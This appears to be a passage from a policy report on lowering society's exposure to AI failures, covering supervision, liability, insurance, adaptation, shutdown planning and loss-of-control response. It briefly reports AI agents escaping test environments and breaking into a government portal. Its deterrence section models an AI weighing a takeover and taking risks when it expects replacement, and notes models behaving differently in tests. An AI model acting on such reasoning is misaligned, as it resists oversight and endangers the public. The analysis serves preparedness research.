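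That may soon change in the EU. Officials indicated at a conference in Paris on December 2 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. AI companies have expressed interest in joining the scheme, but no timetable exists (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The Treasury has designated the cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but British oversight doesn't automatically extend to those models because it covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system.

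If a bank uses a developer's model only through another company's software, as the hospital did with its dictation system, a register of contracts may also leave out that developer.

Supervision could help even a firm that refuses to buy a fallback. If supervision halved the chance of failure in the payments example to 10%, society's expected loss would fall from £2 million to £1 million a year. But the company's own expected saving from a fallback would also fall, from £0.4 million to £0.2 million, so it would have even less reason to buy one. Designation could then act like a levee, making failure less likely but also discouraging firms from preparing for it. Both regimes still leave financial firms responsible for managing their suppliers, and British rules forbid designated suppliers from presenting their status as the regulators' approval.

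Supplier supervision also covers only part of the problem. Third parties caused a third of technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Both schemes protect the financial sector, so a hospital that uses the same model as a bank benefits only if the supplier improves its service for everyone.

### Liability for harm to others

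If the payments company had to compensate the people it harmed, it would count their losses as its own. It doesn't have to pay for all of them before its decision changes. When it is liable for a share *s* of the £8 million, it buys the fallback if:

0.2 × (2 + 8s) > 1

That is true when *s* is above 37.5%.

| What the company must pay others | Its expected saving from the fallback | Does it buy? |
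|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0.4 million | No |
| A quarter of their losses | £0.8 million | No |
| Half of their losses | £1.2 million | Yes |
| All of their losses | £2 million | Yes |
| All of their losses, but the company has only £4 million | £0.8 million | No |

The last case seriously limits what liability can do. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a small firm that could cause a huge loss has too little reason to prevent it, however strict the law.

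The injured party often also has to prove negligence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The fallback costs £1 million and the expected harm to others is £1.6 million (0.2 × 8), so the company would be negligent for not buying it. A court can't do this calculation without knowing the 20% probability. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was careless, so the court doesn't have to estimate the probability. The company still has to guess it when deciding what to buy.

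The EU has moved in that direction with a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI, and victims have to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A shop that loses a day's trade can't claim under it, and English and American courts seldom let third parties recover purely financial losses through negligence claims either. If most of the £8 million is lost trade, the company might pay less than the 37.5% that would change its decision.

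Even when the law allows a claim, the victim may struggle to work out whom to sue. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), which summarizes a study by the broker WTW, describes how model developers, data providers, companies that build AI into products, and users dispute financial losses. When AI causes injury, courts tend to ask whether someone took reasonable care in deploying and supervising it, which gives a hospital a reason to keep records of its drills.

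### Insurers and AI losses

Insurance can strengthen liability by pricing risk in advance. If the payments company were liable for everything, an insurer might charge it about £2 million a year without the fallback and almost nothing with it. The company would buy the fallback to save on the premium. But an insurer that never checks for a fallback will charge the same either way, so the policy removes the incentive that liability created.

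Many existing insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers may be covering AI losses they haven't priced, and nobody finds out until a customer makes a claim. WTW calls this "silent AI". Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks before 2019. Some are now removing the ambiguity by excluding AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that by September 2026, thousands of general liability policies included a generative AI exclusion drafted by ISO, which writes standard American policy wording. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional error policies and that most customers hadn't checked their policies.

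*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes an insurance market split over AI coverage, with no clear standard. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in keeping it available. Some insurers do sell it, including Munich Re, which has offered policies since 2018 that pay out if an AI system performs worse than promised.

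Shared models make AI failures hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing £1 million in an AI failure. It expects ten claims a year, costing £10 million. If the failures are independent, a £20 million reserve has only about a 0.15% chance of falling short in a given year. If every firm uses the same model and the failures always happen together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average yearly cost is the same, but the reserve would cover only 2% of the £1 billion. WTW considers such shared dependence the hardest AI risk for insurers, since one failure could bring claims from thousands of customers under several kinds of policy.

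An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the firm, which may encourage the firm to buy a fallback if it knows about the exclusion. But the people it harms may get nothing if it goes bankrupt. Governments sometimes back insurance for losses that private insurers won't cover, as the United States does for terrorism. A government that did the same for AI could require firms to have a tested fallback in return. Without that requirement, public money could encourage firms to rely more on AI.

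### Avoid, defend and remedy

Governments can also plan for harm that no company is likely to pay for. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to reduce AI risk. One is to change which AI capabilities exist and who can use them. The other, adaptation, is to change the rest of society so that a given set of capabilities does less harm. The paper predicts that capabilities will get harder to control as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

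Bernardi and colleagues trace a chain from the use of an AI system, through an initial harm, to its wider impact. Adaptation can break the chain by avoiding the use, defending against the harm or remedying the impact. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular person. The criminal aims to steal secrets from a weapons manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state.

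| Stage | What happens | What could be done |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The criminal prepares and sends the emails | The company makes staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Defend | An employee is fooled and the criminal gets in | The company trains staff, flags suspicious emails, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | The foreign state uses the secrets | The company keeps some false documents among the real ones, and the government discourages staff with vital know-how from working for that state |

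The stages describe when a measure takes effect, which may be long after someone puts it in place. For example, the company has to plant the false documents before the theft. The stages also correspond only loosely to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hiding staff names reduces the hazard by making an attack less likely, training reduces vulnerability, and restricting access to the files reduces exposure.

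The exercise begins with a specific threat, so it can't plan directly for a failure nobody has imagined. But some of the measures it produces would also help against other threats. Restricting access to the files would also help against a bribed employee or a hijacked AI agent. False documents would help against most thieves, but they might also mislead the company's own agents. Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as illustrations and make no claims about their merits. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. A government can build that capacity before it knows what the next threat will be, by hiring investigators and setting up a system for reporting incidents.

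### Measuring a country's capacity

A government cannot tell whether it is investing enough without some measure of how well it could cope. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce risk over the longer term.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
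|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health and density; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Supply of cybersecurity professionals; how quickly people install fixes | Emergency plans; stocks of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; protection of critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic genetic material; long-term planning |

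Other indicators, such as national income per person and tax revenue as a share of the economy, apply to both risks. There is no separate group of indicators for exposure. Reliance on digital services counts as vulnerability, although it largely describes what an attack could reach.

Some indicators are rough proxies. For example, the number of people using GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could be used to estimate the supply of cybersecurity professionals. That number is easy to get, but a country may have many app developers and few people who can restore a hospital's network.

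Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data but did not attempt an overall score. Their main difficulty was judging whether Australia was resilient enough without a defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only whether Australia does better than other countries. They still identified improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better cybersecurity practice across government.

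The following June, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The break-in fits the advice about government cybersecurity but hardly validates the framework, since almost any government would have received the same advice. The trial mainly showed that analysts can find data for some indicators. It did not test whether countries with better scores suffer less, and Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators "indicative only". Researchers could test the indicators by scoring many countries now, waiting for a failure that affects most of them, and checking whether those with higher scores recovered faster.

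Evidence on the measures themselves is also limited, Bengio and colleagues found in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. They still consider societal resilience necessary because they expect developers' safeguards to miss some incidents. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. Evidence should be easier to gather for some of these than for others. Researchers can test a detection tool on thousands of images in a day, and a hospital can rehearse an outage, but a new response agency might wait years for an emergency that tests it.

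### Resilience as a national advantage

Jackson argues that fallbacks help a country win the AI race, though a government that sees AI as a race may expect them to make it lose. American strategists often describe AI as several races at once, including races to build the most advanced systems, spread them through the economy and gain military power from them. Jackson compares reaching advanced AI first to winning a sprint that is followed by a marathon. In the marathon, benefits arrive over many years, accidents cancel some of them, and the winner is whoever gains the most after losses.

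Jackson expects AI accidents to be routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Most AI accidents might do far less harm than a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel much of what a country gains from AI.

An invented example shows how a country that adopts advanced AI later could overtake one that adopts it at once. Country A starts immediately, gaining 100 a year but losing 40 to accidents, which leaves 60. Country B starts three years later with better safeguards and loses only 20 a year, which leaves 80. After *t* years, A has 60*t* and B has 80(*t* − 3), so B catches up after 12 years. If B's safeguards cost 10 a year, it keeps 70 and catches up after 21 years. Both times are too long to reassure a country that expects the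 competition to be decided within a decade.

The argument also assumes that A doesn't improve its own safeguards or use its lead to shut B out. Jackson presents hypothetical scenarios and doesn't estimate which is likely. The argument is stronger where a country gets the benefit of its own precautions, as when its hospitals keep working through an outage. It gives a country little reason to prevent losses abroad, because a country gains no advantage by protecting its rivals.

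Jackson also leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed within a country. A country could benefit overall while one part of its population receives most of the gains and another suffers most of the accidents.

### Should everyone else pay?

Developers earn money from AI, but others would pay for most of the measures described so far. Critics can fairly object that reducing exposure shifts the burden from the companies that create a danger to the people who live with it. A monthly practice shift for 60 triage nurses costs one hospital about £160,000 a year. At that rate, 500 hospitals would spend £80 million a year preparing for the failure of a product that its developer sells at a profit. Worse, the developer might use those preparations to justify spending less on safety.

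One reply is that adaptation need not replace pressure on developers. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a complement to controls on AI capabilities, and several of their recommendations apply to developers, including testing models before release and releasing them in stages. Developers also can't prevent some hazards, such as a government ordering a withdrawal or criminals misusing a rival's model.

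More importantly, the party that acts doesn't have to be the one that pays. Only the hospital can train its nurses, because only it knows how its triage works, but a developer could pay for the training through liability, a contract or a levy on sales. In the payments example, the company would buy the fallback if it received a subsidy of just over £0.6 million a year. Society would still come out £1 million ahead, because the subsidy only moves money from one party to another.

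This answers the objection only if someone collects the money. A hospital that starts practicing now pays the full cost, and a levy may never pass. Whoever set the levy also wouldn't know which developer's model will fail, so careful companies might subsidize careless ones unless those with better records paid a lower rate.

The burden is hardest to shift in poorer countries. Low income and weak public services are among the vulnerabilities that Gandhi and colleagues would measure, so the countries that most need fallbacks may be least able to afford them. Few of these countries have an AI developer to tax. They could tax AI services sold within their borders, but the sellers might pass the tax on to the hospitals it was supposed to help.

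## Does lower exposure help if control of an AI system is lost?

A hospital that rehearses an outage assumes that its AI system will stay off once somebody switches it off, but this may be false after a loss of control. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 do not meet this definition, because their developers could still stop them.

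### The case for prevention alone

People can lower their exposure to a faulty triage tool by using it less, but using AI less offers little protection against a system that acts on its own. If such a system attacked the power grid, the attack would affect every home on the grid, including the homes of people who had never used AI.

An AI system outside human control might also leave nobody able to recover. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the ability to cope may then be zero. The risk equation divides by this ability, so the risk would be unlimited, and halving exposure would still leave it unlimited. They argue that existential risks "cannot be tolerated even once" because the failure would be permanent.

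Liu and colleagues argue for studying exposure and vulnerability, except for a few enormous hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes the region around Earth uninhabitable or the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. They don't mention AI among these exceptions, but an AI system that could defeat any human defense would be another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take that view of superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and call for an international halt to its development. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, cites the book for the assumption that nobody could manage a loss of control, and blames that assumption for the shortage of research on how to respond to one.

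The equation supports prevention less than it seems to. If the ability to cope is zero, the risk remains unlimited even when the hazard is halved, so by this measure prevention doesn't help either unless it is perfect. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a more useful measure, which counts reliability in nines. A safeguard that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. If catastrophes arrive at random at a steady rate, each extra nine makes the average wait for the next one ten times longer. If lower exposure stopped nine out of ten losses of control from becoming permanent, the average wait for a permanent catastrophe would also be ten times longer.

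### Three layers of defense

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a danger has to get through. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction is:

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 20%, the probability of extinction would be 1%. Halving any one of the three would reduce it to 0.5%.

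Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which chance is easiest to halve. If a large asteroid hits Earth, *g* is close to 100% and almost nothing can lower it, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food. With a large budget, they would usually fund all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. A hostile AI agent makes the last layer harder to strengthen, since it could search for survivors and anticipate their plans.

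If *g* and *e* are both stuck near 100%, only prevention helps. People disagree about how likely that is, and what they should fund depends largely on their answer. Suppose the chance that a catastrophe starts is 10%. In a hopeless world, a catastrophe always ends in extinction. In a manageable one, *g* and *e* are 50% and 20%, as before.

| Belief | Chance of extinction | Reduction from halving *c* | Reduction from halving *g* where possible |
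|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the world is hopeless | 9.1% | 4.55 points | 0.05 points |
| 10% sure the world is hopeless | 1.9% | 0.95 points | 0.45 points |

Someone with the first belief would fund a better response only if it cost about one-ninetieth as much as equally large progress on prevention. Someone with the second belief would fund it if it cost about half as much. The calculation assumes that preparation can't change which world we are in, which Gruetzemacher disputes.

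### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher treats the two halves of the safety report's definition separately. If people could regain control, but only at extreme cost, officials need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. A plan for afterwards is useless if regaining control is impossible, so the work has to be done before control is lost.

The manageable cases divide again into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which no system intends to. In an accidental case, for example, agents that trade with one another might use up a market's cash faster than people can intervene.

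Breaking the links between the agents should end an accident of that sort, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that are easy to reset. An adversary would adapt to a stop, so officials would instead take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The framework has three classes of severity.

| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial system |
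|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and closed environments within an organization | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and division of national networks | Shutdown of networks and data centers |
| 2 | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Officials might also choose the wrong column of the framework. A wave of strange transactions could come from an accident or an adversary, and a government that mistook an attack by an adversary for an accident might reset the system too soon. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and lists this as a limitation.

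The first of the framework's two kinds of resilience keeps recovery physically possible, however capable AI becomes. For instance, a robot could be built to stop working unless it regularly received cryptographic permission from infrastructure that people control. Large power plants could keep a manual shutdown that nobody can bypass through a network. These measures reduce exposure by limiting what an uncontrolled system can reach. Whether people can regain control depends on the world around the AI as well as on the AI, so the measures could also make recovery possible, though extremely costly, where it would otherwise be impossible.

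This argument relies on limits that no intelligence can overcome. A switch with no network connection is a good candidate for such a limit, although an AI system might persuade the person guarding it. Cryptography looks less certain after the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026. In these examples, Gruetzemacher assumes that systems secure today would also withstand a superintelligence.

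The method also calls for a list of every scenario in which control would be impossible to regain. Under severe uncertainty nobody can complete such a list, and an adversary needs only one route that is missing from it. A manual switch is still useful against many unlisted routes, because people can use it to cut the power without knowing how the system got in.

### Bearing a shutdown

The second kind of resilience lets society live through the shutdown itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that turning off a country's data centers for a week would cost £20 billion and leaving an uncontrolled AI system running would cost £100 billion. If a shutdown is certain to stop the system, ordering one is worthwhile on average when the chance that a warning of lost control is genuine exceeds 20%. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers had working fallbacks, the shutdown might cost only £5 billion,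 which would lower that threshold to 5%.

| Chance that the shutdown stops the system | Warning must be at least this likely to be genuine: shutdown costs £20 billion | Shutdown costs £5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |

Fallbacks let officials act on weaker evidence, and so probably earlier, before the system has spread. They will also act on more false alarms. If every warning were only just above the 5% threshold, about 19 shutdowns in 20 would be unnecessary, and the public might stop cooperating. The arithmetic is also a poor guide when the possible loss is human extinction, because it would justify a shutdown on almost any warning.

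A country that can't run its hospitals, payments or food supply without AI can't credibly threaten to switch AI off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same problem in a single organization, which may still have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no acceptable way to manage without it. When the US government had Claude Fable 5 switched off, customers could use other models. An order covering every advanced model would leave them with only fallbacks that don't use AI.

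Past outages give some idea of the harm a shutdown would cause. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access for five days in early 2011. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost at about $90 million, but far fewer services depended on the internet then. When the Spanish and Portuguese power grids failed in April 2025, operators restored most of the supply within a day, partly with electricity from France and Morocco. After a worldwide shutdown, no neighboring country could supply electricity. The outage could also last much longer, because officials would have to check that no copy of the AI system would restart when the power returned.

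### What officials found they lacked

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four tabletop exercises that RAND ran to test how officials might handle a loss of control over AI. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

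In all four exercises, players doubted that the United States could shut down computer-controlled machinery on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to disconnect them. They wanted manual backups, secure communications and a plan written in advance. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second stage.

Before they knew who was responsible, the players also favored incompatible responses. An attack by China would call for military preparations against China, while an attack by a rogue AI agent would call for rapid cooperation with China. The players identified a few steps that made sense in either case, including strengthening defenses around critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

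The exercises show what experienced people think is missing, but they can't show whether backups would work against a real system, because the designers decided how far the agents had spread. Players might have been more hopeful about a shutdown if the agent had been slower, or seen no point in backups if it had been faster.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also written for RAND, concentrates on detection, which Gruetzemacher leaves out. It finds no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommends shared criteria for detection, regular training exercises at AI companies and fast containment measures. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A country with excellent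 fallbacks could therefore still order the shutdown too late.

### Is preparation politically easy?

Gruetzemacher calls resilience measures "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike slowing AI development or solving alignment. Governments are paying attention. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a California law and a US Senate bill as signs of growing concern about loss of control. In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposed borrowing from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing.

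Laws and plans are much cheaper than spare power stations, so this attention is weak evidence that governments would pay for the rest. In early 2025, RAND researchers surveyed 24 US experts about legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes and found limited optimism about the measures' feasibility (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The survey covered 11 broad categories of measures, so it is only indirect evidence about fallbacks.

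Gruetzemacher's own paper qualifies the claim. It says circuit breakers should be relatively easy to adopt politically, because stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. But it calls preparations for escalation "politically expensive", and says that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The claim is therefore most convincing for circuit breakers, but these are the measures least suited to the worst cases.

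The paper gives no cost estimates. If preparations cost £2 billion a year and reduced the cost of a shutdown from £20 billion to £5 billion, the savings would cover the expense only if a shutdown happened at least every seven or eight years. Few people expect that, so most of the justification has to come from a lower chance of catastrophe or from other uses. Finland, for example, keeps emergency stocks of grain, fuel and medicines for war and other crises, and these would also help during an AI shutdown. Permission checks in robots have fewer other uses, though they might stop a human hacker.

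### Would preparation deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation would deter an adversarial AI system. If people can survive a shutdown, they are more likely to order one, so a system planning to take control has less chance of success. The paper doesn't test this argument.

The reasoning depends on what the system expects to happen if it does nothing. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and waiting at 20. It would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 20%, so preparations that cut this chance from 50% to 10% would deter it. But if its developer were about to replace it with a model that has different goals, waiting might be worth only 5, and a 10% chance of success would be enough for it to try. The paper notes that systems that expect replacement may take significant risks.

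A deterred system might also wait. If society came to depend more on AI in the meantime, the threat of a shutdown would become less credible and the system's chance of success would rise again. Researchers could test for deterrence by giving models simulated opportunities to seize control and varying how well people had prepared. But Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently in tests, which would make the results hard to interpret. Until there is better evidence, a government should be able to justify its preparations without counting on deterrence.

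### Infrastructure failure and permanent catastrophe

A long failure of power and communications would be a disaster, but people might recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore separates it from three permanent outcomes: humanity dies out, civilization collapses beyond repair, or people survive but permanently lose any real influence over their future. Anyone who claims that an infrastructure failure would lead to one of these has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, because even decades without recovery wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible.

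The paper writes the total chance of a permanent outcome in two parts, which in simpler notation are:

P = p(1 − Q) + d

Here *p* is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if such a catastrophe happens, and *d* is the chance of a permanent outcome without one. The paper doesn't estimate any of these, so the following figures are invented. They are for a case in which a country's preparations work well against failures it could have recovered from anyway, and less well against the rest.

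| | Without preparations | With preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe followed by recovery | 9% | 1% |
| Catastrophe with a permanent outcome | 1% | 0.5% |
| Permanent outcome without a catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| Total chance of a permanent outcome | 2% | 1.5% |

The preparations cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1.5%, but they cut the chance of a permanent outcome by only a quarter. *Q* drops from 90% to 67% because most of the catastrophes they prevent are recoverable. An analyst who looked only at *Q* would wrongly conclude that the preparations had made the world more dangerous.

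Most evidence about fallbacks comes from outages that people recovered from, so it supports the claim that lower exposure would reduce recoverable disasters. Extending that claim to permanent disasters requires a further argument. For example, Gruetzemacher argues that a bearable shutdown would let officials stop an AI system in time.

### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any attack or outage. Gruetzemacher, citing Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describes a society that depends on AI for so long that it loses survival skills or control over infrastructure, or can no longer collectively decide to switch the systems off. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a similar outcome enfeeblement, in which humanity loses so much know-how that it can't govern itself.

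Harm can come from how much people have handed over to AI, even if every system works as its owners intended. In that case, the hazard can't be separated from exposure in the risk equation. Using AI for fewer critical tasks is therefore a form of prevention, so even people who think only prevention counts have a reason to support it.

Circuit breakers are poorly suited to gradual loss of control, because they need a sudden change to trigger them and dependence on AI grows slowly. Yet they would be the remedy under Gruetzemacher's classification, which treats gradual loss as accidental. Suppose a country needs 40% of its original capacity for manual work to get through a shutdown, and loses 5% of its remaining capacity each year. It falls below 40% in the eighteenth year, when the annual loss is smaller than in any year before. If a breaker did trip after that, it would cut off services that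 nobody could replace.

A government could instead decide in advance how many days hospitals, banks and food distributors must be able to operate without AI, and require them to show every year that they can. They would have to pay for staff and practice to prevent skill loss. Firms would object if their foreign competitors faced no such rule, and in most years the public would see only higher prices.

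Maintaining a minimum level of services also wouldn't protect people's influence over decisions. A country might pass every hospital drill while its ministries followed AI advice on budgets and defense that no official felt able to reject. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* focuses on whether people can reverse such delegation in practice, even if they keep the legal right to do so. Auditors could count how often officials overrule or replace an AI system, but a low number might mean either that the advice is good or that nobody can judge it anymore. They would learn more by having a separate team prepare part of the budget without AI and checking whether the ministry could use the result.

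## Where does the comparison with natural disasters break down?

When people gradually hand over too many decisions to AI, their exposure itself causes the harm, whereas an earthquake doesn't get stronger when more people live nearby. Some of the other differences between AI and natural hazards weaken the case for lower exposure, and others strengthen it.

### Deployment can create the hazard

Reducing exposure to AI may also reduce the hazard itself, whereas moving half of a town's residents out of a seismic zone doesn't weaken the next earthquake. A company that switches off half of its AI agents, for example, may also remove some of the ways they could fail. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, warns that AI systems that each work as intended can become unstable or dangerous once people link them. Its examples include automated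 trading programs whose interactions cause rapid swings in prices, a hazard that wouldn't exist if only one firm used such a program.

A simple model can represent this. Let exposure, E, equal 1 when a company uses AI everywhere it had planned to, and keep vulnerability at 1. The hazard is then:

H = 1 + E

The 1 stands for hazards that exist whatever the company does, such as criminals who use AI, and the E for those that its own deployment adds. At full deployment, the risk is 2 × 1 = 2. At half deployment, it is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a cut of 62.5%. If the hazard were fixed, as in the earlier argument that the probability cancels out, halving exposure would cut the risk by only 50%. The case for lower exposure is therefore stronger for AI than for earthquakes.

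Wider use can also make a system safer, because more users report more faults. A health service that limits its triage tool to 2,000 patients a day will probably discover a rare fault later than one that allows 10,000. If risk is hazard times exposure (E), and the hazard is 3 − E, halving exposure from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 2 to 1.25. That is a 37.5% reduction, compared with 50% if the hazard were constant. Reducing exposure is likely to help more with failures that arise from interactions between systems than with a fault that every copy contains and the developer can fix once somebody reports it.

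Deploying AI is more like operating a gas field that causes earthquakes than like living near a natural fault. Gas extraction at Groningen in the Netherlands set off hundreds of small earthquakes, the strongest of magnitude 3.6 in 2012, and the Dutch government ended production in 2023.

### Attackers who move

Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI tool and a gang attacks one of them each year. If five hospitals remove the tool, the gang can still attack one of the other five. Each remaining hospital's yearly chance of an attack rises from 10% to 20%, and the total stays at one. In the equation, a fixed amount of attack that shifts to whatever is still exposed gives:

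H = 2 ÷ E

Multiplying by E gives a risk of 2, however far exposure falls, as long as something is still exposed.

| Exposure | Risk with a fixed hazard (H = 2) | Deployment adds to the hazard (H = 1 + E) | Users help find faults (H = 3 − E) | Attackers move (H = 2 ÷ E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2 |

The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 moved in this way within one company. In June, they infected the computer of an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets that hold Binance's currency. Constantin (2026) explains in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned whom the engineer worked with, and they targeted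 a colleague next.

AI may make it easier for attackers to find their next target. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) describes two thefts in April that brought in almost $600 million. The investigations firm TRM Labs says the attackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design the attacks.

Studies of ordinary crime suggest that protecting one place often doesn't shift crime elsewhere. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular place. They found signs of displaced crime in 26% of their observations and signs that the benefit spread beyond the protected place in 27%. The evidence on terrorism is less encouraging. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that other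 kinds of hostage-taking increased. Hackers may resemble terrorists more than ordinary criminals in this respect, since they can reach a target on another continent as easily as one next door. This is an inference from how hackers work, and only counts of attacks before and after a change in exposure could confirm it.

If only a share *s* of the prevented attacks moves elsewhere, the risk becomes:

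2 × (E + s(1 − E))

If exposure is halved but a quarter of the prevented attacks shift to other targets, the risk falls from 2 to 1.25. With an earthquake, halving exposure would be expected to reduce the risk to 1.

If every attack moves to another target, a hospital that removes its tool protects itself, but its neighbors are attacked instead. A measure that reduces what a successful attacker can take helps everyone. The Binance thieves emptied "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet. If Binance had kept less money in them, the thieves would have had less to steal, whichever engineer they had tricked. Keeping less money there might also attract fewer attacks, though customers would sometimes have to wait longer to make withdrawals.

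### Short records

An engineer designing a bridge can often look up a century of river levels. By contrast, Zanotti and colleagues note that many AI systems are so new that little data exists on how people use them or what goes wrong. To be 95% confident that a failure has less than a 1% chance of happening each year, an operator would need about 300 years without one. If the developer replaces its model every six months, no version will run long enough to provide that evidence.

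Pooling experience from many hospitals may add little if they all use the same model, because a hidden fault could affect all of them on the same day. Six hundred hospitals that each use a version for six months have 300 years of experience between them, but we may learn little more from it than from one hospital's six months.

The Federation of American Scientists finds that evidence is scarcest for the highest-stakes uses of AI, with few if any cases of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear crisis. Analysts have to rely on simulations, exercises in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and evidence from related fields. Simulations may leave out how an enemy would adapt, and testers can only try attacks they think of. The Federation doesn't expect the gap to close over time in military uses, because the technology changes faster than experience accumulates. It also warns that people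 who lack evidence fall back on historical parallels that only partly fit. People who compare AI with earthquakes risk making the same mistake.

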